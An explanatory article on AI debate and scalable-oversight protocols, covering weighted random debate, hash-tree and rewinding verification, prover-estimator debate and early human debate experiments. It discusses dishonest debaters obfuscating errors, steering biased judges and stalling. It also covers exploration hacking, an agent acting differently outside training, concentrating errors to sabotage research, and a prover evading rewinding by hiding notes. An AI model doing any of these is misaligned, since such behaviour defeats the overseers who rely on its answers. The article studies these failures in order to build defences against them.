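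Solving the dual can take a lot of work. For the 66 studies, each of the quadrillions of possible groups of 17 adds a condition. Symmetry gives the answer immediately here because the studies are interchangeable. An irregular rule over 99 subclaims would lack this symmetry, which is a practical reason to agree on simple aggregation rules.

### What the studies and the chain cost

When the defender claims 66 of the 99 studies, at least 17 of those must be bad to reverse the majority. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the 33 conceded studies get 0. Any 17 of the claimed studies then have a total weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. When the defender claims only 50 studies, each one is a crux with weight 1, so the sensitivity is 50.

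| Argument | Sensitivity of each split | Rounds | Lowest chance of exposing a false conclusion | Debates for 95% | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies | 3.9 | 1 | 1 in 3.9 | 11 | 99 |
| 50 of 99 studies | 50 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 149 | 99 |
| Three levels, each 66 of 99 | 3.9 | 3 | 1 in 59 | 174 | 970,299 |
| 64-step chain, in quarters | 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 64 |
| 64-step chain, in halves | 2 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 64 |

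The rule is most useful for the three-level argument. Suppose the soundness of each study depends on a majority of 99 smaller points, each of those depends on a majority of 99 more, and the defender always claims that 66 of each 99 are true. Nobody could read all 970,299 leaves, but 174 checks are enough for a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion.

For the chain, the weights are all equal, so the method is a plain random draw. Splitting the chain into halves instead of quarters lowers the sensitivity of each split from 4 to 2 but doubles the number of rounds, so the chance of finding the error stays the same. A limit on sensitivity is therefore of little use without a limit on the number of rounds.

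Repeating the debate works so well in theory because an honest defender never loses, which lets the judge reject a claim after a single loss. Real defenders make mistakes. Suppose the defender claims 66 studies and is wrong about one of them. The conclusion is true, but 11 draws have a 15% chance of including the bad study. The judge can avoid most of these wrong rejections by tolerating a few losses. A judge who draws 30 times and rejects after three losses would catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time and wrongly reject this true one about 1% of the time.

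In deeper trees, the judge has less room to tolerate lost debates, because a false conclusion may lose only one debate in 59. Li and colleagues define truth at the leaves as the judge's answer, so their theorem doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge got 1% of leaves wrong, an honest defender would lose at least one of the 174 debates 83% of the time. A judge who allowed for this would need more debates to tell an honest defender from one defending a false conclusion.

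### Why another protocol can't do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which holds even if the checker sees the whole argument tree, has the help of an honest challenger and can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgements to give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false. For 95% reliability, that means at least 53 judgements in the three-level argument and 58 in the chain, compared with the 174 and 191 debates above.

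The proof uses the liar's lottery. If the checker asks *m* questions, there is some sensitive block of leaves that it has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking about. Reversing the human judgements in that block reverses the conclusion, but the checker can't detect the change unless it asks about a leaf in the block.

The bound assumes that every leaf poses a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn a person's answer about a leaf is to ask. If the answers followed a known pattern, the checker could work out some of them from others. Li and colleagues conclude that debate theory has to relax the black-box assumption to go further. They find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement, as the classical proofs would require, but leave open whether a weaker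 assumption would be enough. They also suggest that the challenger might use its ability to solve the same problems as the defender.

The lower bound counts the challenger's and the judge's questions together, so it doesn't rule out saving the judge's time. A challenger that predicts human judgement well could play out the 174 debates with the defender and bring the judge only a leaf where it expects the defender to be wrong. The challenger would then do most of the checking.

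### True arguments that lose

An honest defender can lose under this rule without making a mistake. Suppose the parties agree on three rounds and a limit of 3.9. Splitting the 64-step calculation into quarters gives a sensitivity of 4, so the defender loses in the first round even if all 64 steps are right. Splitting it into halves would satisfy the limit but take six rounds. Raising the limit would require more debates. For a chain of about a million steps, a 95% chance of finding one error takes about three million debates.

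Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural where people have to make fuzzy judgements. They think one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on such judgements at every step and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of published studies, but harder to accept for contracts, code and mathematical proofs, where one mistake can make the whole thing wrong even when each step is easy to judge. If a contract is acceptable only when all 200 of its clauses are, its sensitivity is 200, however clear the clauses are.

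Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks more robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. This protects a true conclusion against isolated slips by raters, but it doesn't make a chain easier to check at random. Suppose three raters judge each of the 64 steps and the majority decides. The defender reports 192 answers and can hide the error in step 39 by misreporting only two. The probability that a randomly drawn answer is one of the misreported ones is 1 in 96, compared with 1 in 64 when one rater judges each step.

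Deriving the result many times over doesn't help either. Suppose the defender offers 99 separate derivations, each 64 steps long, and says they are all right. The conclusion follows if most of them are. Each derivation is a long chain that a single wrong step can ruin, so 50 errors among the 6,336 steps are enough to make most of the derivations wrong. A random draw may then find an error only one time in 127.

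### Doing without an opponent

In the weighted protocol, the challenger solves a linear program and draws a subclaim. An ordinary computer program could do both, so a second AI may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues set out to avoid using a second AI, because debate relies on two AIs of equal ability and on at least one of them telling the truth. In their protocols, a single AI, the prover, has to convince a much weaker verifier.

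Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such method works for all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer, as in the chain. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. Their most efficient protocol for this case has three stages.

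1. The prover carries out the whole computation, records every question it would put to a person along with the answer, and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint is a hash tree like the one used in the halving method.
2. Using a short cryptographic proof, the prover shows that the list matches the fingerprint and that the computation, given those answers, produces the claimed result.
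3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks the answers against human judgement.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that 2/ε draws miss all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. With ε = 10%, the verifier checks 20 answers and misses every wrong answer at most about 12% of the time. The prover can't adjust its answers to suit the draw, because it sent the fingerprint before the draw. Classical proof methods also become usable in the second stage, because the human answers are now ordinary data and only the spot checks involve human judgement.

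The draws are uniform, so they can be less efficient than weighted ones. If 17 of the 66 claimed studies are bad, a uniform draw from all 99 studies has a 17% chance of picking a bad one, while a draw from only the 66 has a 26% chance. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition as a special case of their own condition, with all weights equal.

The two methods also measure the margin in different places. Suppose only 49 of the 99 studies really support the conclusion, and the prover lies about one more to get a majority of 50. The true answers are one study away from a different result, so the computation isn't robust and the guarantee of Chen and colleagues doesn't apply. In the weighted debate, the defender's own answers must have a margin, so the challenger wins by showing that a majority of 50 is too sensitive.

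Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, in which the number of human judgements grows with how many levels deep the questions depend on each other's answers. Another version does not require the computation to be robust, but it does require the oracle to behave like a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one query, because a false table of answers disagrees with the true polynomial almost everywhere. One can extend an ordinary database to such a polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgement behaves like a low-degree polynomial.

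A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the verifier controls the machine the prover runs on. The verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has worked out its list of answers. It then asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The prover can't tailor an answer to the earlier questions because it doesn't remember them. This fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

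Rewinding removes the need for cryptography, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage now that AI-discovered results are putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. The number of human judgements still grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the original computation.

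They also built the first working version of such a protocol. It uses the type of judge from the original digit experiment, which names a digit after seeing six pixels. The computation shows this judge up to 67 million random six-pixel views of one image and checks whether most of its guesses are a certain digit. The verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 guesses at every computation size, and accepted a false result with probability below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the prover took about 59 times as long.

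The number of checks stayed flat as the number of views grew because reversing the majority always required changing about 30% of the guesses. Guan and colleagues had selected 50 images with a comfortable margin, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks have one. They also acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as there were checks. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next, and the experiment included neither.

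Both single-prover methods require a description of the computation before checking starts, so the verifier knows what the prover is supposed to do but is too weak to do it. In the weighted debate, however, the defender can invent its argument tree as it goes, as long as each split follows the agreed aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier who doesn't know how to perform the task, as when a person trains a model to do something nobody can yet do.

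## Letting the defender choose, against the opponent's probabilities

When the challenger chooses which claim to attack, a flaw that nobody can find helps the defender. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have the challenger only estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The defender then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the defender can't identify a wrong probability and earns almost nothing.

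In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. Under the new rule, the reviewer can express doubt about each part of the function, and the programmer has to show that some of this doubt is misplaced, for example by supplying tests.

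The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem. It also changes how fast the rewards grow and which arguments the protocol can handle.

### How a round works

Before the first round, the defender answers the question and the challenger gives its probability that the claim in dispute is true. Each round then follows the same steps.

1. The defender says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
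2. The challenger gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. These add up to a probability for each single subclaim.
3. A trusted source of randomness draws one combination from these probabilities, and the aggregation rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim. The verdict determines the defender's reward for the round.
4. The defender picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim.

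After *d* splits, the judge rules on the last claim using evidence from a fresh copy of the defender. This copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate took.

The defender's reward in a round with *k* splits left, counting the current one, is

*s* × (*v* − *p*) / ρ^*k*.

Here *p* is the probability the challenger gave the current claim, and *v* is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The defender's bet *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, *k* is 0 and *v* is the judge's ruling. The number ρ is the limit on sensitivity from the weighted random protocol. The challenger loses whatever the defender gains.

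On average, *v* equals the probability that the challenger's new numbers imply for the claim. So until the judge rules, the defender earns rewards by predicting how the challenger will contradict itself.

The defender also receives an opening bonus of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if a random draw from the challenger's first probability agrees with the defender's answer.

### One false subclaim in four

Suppose the 64-step chain is split into quarters three times, so that ρ is 4. The defender says the result is right, the challenger knows it is wrong, and neither can tell where the mistake is. The challenger says that exactly one of the four blocks is false and gives each a 1/4 probability of being the false one.

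This works only if the challenger gives probabilities to combinations of blocks. If the random draw treated the four blocks as independent, all four would come out true 32% of the time. That would contradict the challenger's statement that the result is certainly wrong, and the defender could exploit the contradiction.

The defender now picks a block. It can only guess, so the block is sound three times out of four, and the challenger's probability is then off by 1/4. The challenger spreads that 1/4 over four smaller blocks in the next split, and over four single steps in the last.

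| Claim under debate | Challenger's probability that it is false | Weight of the reward | What settles the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 steps | 1 | 1/64 | The challenger's numbers for blocks of 16 |
| One block of 16 | 1/4 | 1/16 | Its numbers for blocks of four |
| One block of four | 1/16 | 1/4 | Its numbers for single steps |
| One step | 1/64 | 1 | The judge |

The challenger's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next, so the first three bets bring the defender nothing on average. In the last round, suppose the defender bets that the challenger is too doubtful about the chosen step. The defender is right 63 times out of 64 and gains 1/64 each time. The other time, the debate has landed on step 39 and the defender loses 63/64. The gains and losses cancel exactly, as they would if the defender bet the other way. The defender also misses the opening bonus, because the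 challenger gave the result no chance of being right.

### Why the rewards grow

Now suppose that all 64 steps are correct, the defender knows it, and a dishonest challenger gives the same probabilities as before. The defender bets "too low" every time. The judge always finds the last step correct, so the defender gains 1/64 in every debate. The challenger therefore loses four times as much as an honest challenger, who would have said that the result was certainly right and lost only the opening bonus of 1/256.

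If every round had a weight of 1, the challenger would gain by lying. The opening bonus would also be 1, and the challenger could avoid it by calling a correct result wrong, then spread the lie over the subclaims until only an error of 1/64 was left for the judge to find. With growing weights, the challenger can't reduce the penalty for a lie by spreading it. The error shrinks from 1 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, but the weight rises from 1/64 to 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so their product is 1/64 in every round.

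To lie about the conclusion, the challenger has to doubt individual claims more in some arguments than in others. Suppose the defender truthfully says that 66 of the 99 studies are sound and support the conclusion. To deny that a majority do, the challenger has to count at least 17 of the 66 as failing in every combination it considers possible. The probabilities it gives to each of the 66 failing then add up to at least 17, so for at least one study that probability is at least about 26%, and the defender can pick that study. If the defender claims only 50 studies, the challenger needs to give each only a 2% probability of failing.

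Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if errors in the challenger's probabilities can't grow by more than a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the claim. They show that stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see how much the conclusion changes.

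The 2025 version was stricter and required errors to shrink at every level. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. They proved that this is possible when there is enough independent evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, but only 90% if all three come from the same faulty source. The protocol doesn't check independence, and they ask whether a human judge could do so accurately.

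The newer condition allows errors to grow, so even the chain satisfies it if ρ is large enough. But a larger ρ reduces the reward for honesty, so the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with ρ^*d*, as in the weighted random protocol.

### Probabilities that the defender can't tell from the truth

In the chain, equal probabilities worked because the defender had no information about where the mistake was. Usually a defender has some. For example, it might have evidence that its mistakes tend to occur in steps with negative numbers. The challenger's probabilities then have to reflect this pattern, or the defender could profit by betting on the other steps.

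The soundness proof uses a concept called outcome indistinguishability. Imagine giving the defender sheets of answers to the subclaims of many questions. Some sheets contain the true answers, and others contain random draws from the challenger's probabilities. The probabilities count as indistinguishable from the truth if no test the defender could run tells the two kinds of sheet apart, except by a small margin δ on average. In symbols, every test *f* in a certain class must satisfy

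| average of *f*(*x*, *z*, *h*) with true answers *z* − average of *f*(*x*, *z*, *h*) with *z* drawn from *h* | < δ,

where *x* is the question and *h* is the challenger's set of probabilities. The tests are small computations that may consult the defender. The defender's bets and rewards are computations of this kind, so against such probabilities it can gain less than 2δ on average in each round, apart from the opening bonus.

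Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to construct the probabilities.

1. Start by giving all 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that tells these probabilities from the truth by δ or more.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that the test indicates, and go back to the second step.
4. If there is none, stop.

The procedure is a form of gradient descent, and it stops after at most 9 × 2^*q*/δ² corrections. With four subclaims and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 14,400. A challenger can produce the probabilities by applying the same corrections in order, consulting the defender's strategy each time.

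Nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, because each search for a test requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable challenger exists and is not too large, but not how to find one. Buhl and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether a polynomial-time algorithm could construct the debaters.

The size of the challenger in the proof grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

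where *n* is the length of the question and η is the total amount that a dishonest defender may still gain by spotting errors. The exponential factor arises because the challenger has to keep track of every combination of answers. For four subclaims, *q* × 2^(3*q*) is 16,384. For ten it is about 11 billion, and for 99 studies it is about 10^91. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a small constant.

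The allowance η also has to be small compared with the reward for honesty, which is 1/256 in the chain. If η is 1% of that reward, the whole expression comes to roughly 10^14 times the length of the question to check a 64-step argument. This is only an upper bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much of it is unavoidable. A trained challenger might need far less, for instance by treating all 66 studies alike when nobody can tell them apart.

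For larger arguments, the full argument tree grows by a factor of *q* with each level. If η stays at a fixed share of the honest reward, the challenger in the proof grows by a factor of about ρ² per level. The bound therefore improves on expanding the whole tree only if ρ is smaller than the square root of *q* and the tree is deep enough to offset the exponential factor.

### Completeness and soundness

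The completeness theorem applies to a defender who answers correctly, knows the answer to every subclaim and can split every claim in a stable way. On average over the random draws, this defender earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the challenger does and however much computing power it has.

Soundness means that for every defender there is a challenger of the size given above that holds the defender's average reward to

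(share of questions the defender answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

In the chain, an honest defender earns at least 1/256. A defender that is right on 80% of questions can earn at most 80% of that, plus the small allowance. A developer could therefore use the defender's average reward to judge whether training has worked, provided the challenger has learned to respond nearly as well as it can.

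Together, the two results bound the rate of wrong answers. Suppose the defender could answer all the subclaims on 99% of questions, stable splits exist on 99%, η is 1% of the honest reward, and each debater falls short of its best play by at most 1% of that reward. The defender then gives the wrong answer on fewer than 5% of questions.

Soundness doesn't require stability, because a defender with a false argument can't earn much even if the argument is unstable. But a defender with a true, unstable argument can't earn much either. Suppose the rules set ρ at 2 and the defender splits a correct 64-step chain into quarters, where the true sensitivity is 4. The expected reward for honesty is now 1/16, but a challenger who spreads its doubt evenly can limit the defender to 1/64, which is what a defender would earn if it were right on only a quarter of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore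 describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. But if the debaters use many pieces of evidence to make an argument stable, safety depends on those pieces being independent.

### A challenger that has to know its opponent

The weighted random protocol gives the challenger a dominant strategy, which works whoever it faces. Prover-estimator debate does not.

Suppose a dishonest defender always hides its mistake in the first of the four blocks. A challenger that gives each block a 1/4 probability of being false now does badly. The defender picks the second block, says the challenger's probability is too high, and gains 1/64 when the judge finds a correct step. An honest defender would gain the same amount against these probabilities.

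If the challenger learns the habit and puts all its doubt on the first block, the defender gains nothing. But the defender can then move the mistake to the second block, pick the first, which the challenger is wrongly certain is false, and gain 1/16. No fixed set of probabilities works against every dishonest defender. Drawing one of the four blocks at random would find the false one a quarter of the time, wherever the defender put it.

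The theorem therefore uses a weaker idea, the Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as it can. The leader's strategy is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium if no other strategy would do better, given how the follower would respond to each. Here the defender must lead and the challenger follow, because the probabilities in the proof come from playing the defender against itself many times, which requires the defender's strategy to be fixed first.

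Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker guarantee, because the challenger's winning strategy may depend on the defender's in complicated ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend approximating the guarantee in training by updating the challenger several times for every update to the defender, so that the defender always learns from a well-prepared opponent. An equilibrium that exists in theory may still be hard to reach, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that their agents settled into degenerate strategies.

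The challenger must also have access to what the defender knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the defender knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. Irving answered that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, with the same heuristics. He thinks that if the challenger can also see the defender's thoughts or context, the defender shouldn't be able to hide things from it. He agreed that this fails if the defender is stronger than the challenger or very different from it.

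Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to find claims with a positive tone more probable. The defender writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it can steer the debate to a question the judge will get wrong. The challenger could predict the judge's biased answers instead of the true ones, but biased answers may be inconsistent with each other, so the defender could catch the challenger either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself. Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue. It could make even a full check of every branch, without any of debate's shortcuts, give the wrong result. Letting the defender choose moves the chance to exploit the judge's mistakes from a dishonest challenger to a dishonest defender.

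### Right on average

The soundness guarantee holds on average over the questions that the debaters face in training. A defender that is wrong on 3% of them could satisfy it, and the theorem does not specify which 3%. The reward in a single debate also does not show whether the answer was right. For example, in the chain, a defender of the wrong result gains 1/64 in the last round nearly every time, and only a rare large loss brings its average down to zero.

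Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed an average-case analysis was necessary but left open how to make this precise. The weighted random protocol, which Brown-Cohen helped design, has since provided a worst-case guarantee, which holds on every question, for the same class of stable problems. Li and colleagues accept that an average guarantee is enough for one purpose, training debaters to be honest on all but a small fraction of questions.

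Whether that is good enough depends on what the remaining errors can lead to. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case with prover-estimator debate in mind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, the system is a research agent working in a sealed datacentre, and the developer has to defend four claims about it.

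- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction doesn't drift upwards during deployment.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim involves the average guarantee, and the fourth requires that guarantee to be enough. Buhl and colleagues require a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. They suppose that sabotaging a research project would take at least *Z* bad actions, such as faking data or planting bugs. Since nobody knows where the errors will fall, they assume that each one does as much harm as it could. The developer then has to show that the agent is very unlikely to get *Z* bad actions past the debate in one run.

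The developers reset the datacentre after each run, so errors should not build up from one run to the next. Every action is subject to debate, and the developers keep retraining the agent on the results. A separate checker also debates the final paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

However, an average error rate is not enough for this argument. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent errs on 1% of actions on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run is less than one in a trillion. But an agent that concentrated its errors could make 50 in every fifth run and none in the others, and still average 1%. The developer therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

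The first claim also has a gap. A debater might avoid certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule it out, and that their overall argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

The argument fails when one bad action can do great harm, because retraining afterwards comes too late. The agent might also behave well in training but differently when it matters. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes one of them, but say this would solve only part of the problem. The worst-case guarantee suits such a check better because it applies to each action. Even so, a single debate would rarely expose a bad action.

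### Does this solve obfuscation?

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed.

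Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why. Perhaps she already thought that obfuscation threatened only completeness, or doubted that the existence of a small enough challenger mattered in practice. She answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, and that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

The argument about the 617-digit number shows what she meant. A challenger can assign a small probability of error to each step of the proof behind the primality test, so the honest defender earns very little unless the proof is short. The dishonest argument that the number has no factors also earns very little. The protocol doesn't use the fact that the debaters could find a flaw in the proof far more easily than a factor of the number.

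Barnes would like a protocol that does, so that judges could trust long, fragile arguments whenever the debaters could have found a flaw if there were one. She also hopes the problem rarely comes up, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most things debaters know have a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

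Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would deal with the proof about the primality test, but it wouldn't help with a long chain of judgements that no computer can check.

The discussion under the post turned to how to study empirically how often such chains arise. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. These would test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving said he had been urging the same standard.

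Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step for validity wouldn't expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

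## Who picks the claim, and how its meaning is fixed

The protocols that use weighted draws and probabilities assume that every subclaim has one clear meaning. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people in ordinary English, where claims often had several meanings. They also changed their minds more than once about who should pick the next claim.

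### Physics puzzles and free text

Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two people who understood the physics debated each question before a judge who knew little physics. One debater gave the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

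In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and check whether they judged more accurately than people who had seen nothing, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate weren't reliable either.

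The team then stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and set a target of more than 90% correct answers within 10 minutes. If honesty had the systematic advantage the theory predicts, that advantage should be obvious without statistics. From then on, the researchers mostly tested the rules by debating among themselves and looking for ways to exploit them. Their reports therefore give a good account of how a dishonest debater can cheat but little evidence of how often cheating would succeed.

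The dishonest debaters mainly avoided committing to a precise claim. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater responded by asking what "the density varying" meant and added a question of its own. This was stalling, but a judge could mistake it for a reasonable request.

Barnes explained on AXRP that when two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue, even by reading more closely. A judge who picked the next claim would be guessing, but the debaters know which line of attack will expose an error. The team therefore looked for rules that would use that knowledge.

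### Objections, and who picks among them

By the end of 2019, a debate went as follows.

1. Both debaters support their side with two to four claims, writing at the same time. Each argument, including the statement it supports, has to fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words.
2. Each debater may object to the other's claims or to the way they fit together, again in no more than 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections against it. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
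4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if there is no contested objection left. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the debate.

Both debaters have to make their own case because the team had noticed that whoever frames the problem gains an advantage. Dishonest debaters often broke a question down in a misleading way, and honest debaters did worse when they could only attack that breakdown.

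Barnes and colleagues had no rule for choosing among the contested objections in step 4. For the time being, they let the dishonest debater choose. This is the conservative assumption, because if the honest debater wins even then, it should also win under a fairer rule.

This gives the dishonest side less power than it may seem to. In the 64-step chain, a challenger that knows step 39 is wrong objects only to the block containing steps 33 to 48. The defender can't move the debate to steps 1 to 16, because the challenger hasn't objected to them. The defender could pick one of its own objections to the challenger's argument, but if that argument is sound, it has to defend a false objection. A challenger that doesn't know where the mistake is lacks this protection, because if it objects to all four blocks, the defender can choose one of the three that are sound.

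The rules also left open what a judge should conclude from a concession. If a debate ended because nobody had contested an objection, the team told judges to assume that conceded objections were probably valid and that there were no other obvious ones. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should contest it only if that offers better odds than conceding. A debater may therefore concede for tactical reasons, and the best tactics depend on what the judge infers from concessions.

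### Drawing lots and paying to choose

The December 2020 update by Barnes and Christiano describes a more even-handed rule, in which both debaters propose what to debate next and one proposal is chosen at random. But a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it won the draw, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

Suppose the honest debater needs three choices in a row to get from the original question to a claim the judge can check, and the dishonest debater returns to the original question every time it wins the draw. The debate then takes 14 draws on average, or about 2,000 if the honest debater needs ten choices in a row. A limit on rounds would stop the loop but leave the judge with the original question. Barnes said on AXRP that she was as worried about a dishonest debater forcing a tie as about it winning, because a method that usually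 ends in a tie is useless.

The team's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, a random draw decides who chooses. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep giving up points until the mistake is plain, then win back more than it lost. If the argument is sound, a dishonest debater won't find a mistake that would win back its lost points, however many times it tries.

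For example, suppose a win earns one point and each choice deducts 0.05. In the 64-step chain, a challenger who knows about step 39 loses 0.15 over three choices and wins the point. A challenger who can only guess would lose the same amount for a one in 64 chance of winning, so it does better to stay out. The penalty therefore discourages pointless digressions but doesn't help against an obfuscated argument. It also limits how deep an argument can go, since more than 20 choices would deduct more than the win earns. A smaller penalty would allow deeper arguments but deter stalling less.

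This idea came up again in May 2026 in the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former competitive debater. The post responds to research in which AI critics, trained by debating copies of themselves, learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. American policy debate forbids this. Teams present all their arguments in the opening speeches, each followed by a few minutes of questions, and may not introduce new ones in the closing speeches. The side that has to prove its case speaks last.

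Ethan Elasky, who works on debate between language models, replied in the comments that payments could solve the same problem. If the challenger makes a bad argument at the last moment, the defender can pay for another round and explain what is wrong with it. For free-text debates, he suggested requiring each argument either to appear in the first speech or to answer something new, and training a judge to enforce this.

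He and another former debater, David Africa, doubted that human formats have much more to offer, except as a warning of what can go wrong. Africa described debaters who speak very fast and misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Elasky added that presenting the whole case at the start limits debate to arguments short enough to write out.

### When every claim is true

The debate rules also had to deal with arguments whose claims are all true but don't support the answer. In the ice cube example, one such argument is that the air bubble makes the ice float higher, that the ice floats lower when the air escapes, and that the water level therefore rises. The first two claims are true, so an honest debater who has to choose one of them as the next topic will lose.

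The 2019 rules allowed objections to the structure of an argument. In the 2020 version, every round includes an extra question about which answer to the main question is better, given the answers so far. In the ice example, the honest debater can choose this question as the next topic and explain that when the ice sinks, it only takes up the underwater space that the air used to fill. In the formal protocols, an agreed aggregation rule determines whether the subclaims yield the conclusion. Ordinary arguments rarely have such a rule, so debaters must be able to argue about the inference like any other claim.

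The extra question is only about the answer under debate. Holland and colleagues point out that even debaters who never say anything false have some choice over which true claims the judge sees.

By then, the debaters were arguing about which of two answers was better, instead of whether a claim was true. Barnes and Christiano explain the change with a well-known example, the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is hard to say whether the sentence is true or false, but it is easy to think of a better answer to a question about its king.

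Answers could also be probabilities, which required different scoring. Suppose the honest debater says a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored debaters on how much evidence the outcome gave for one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09.

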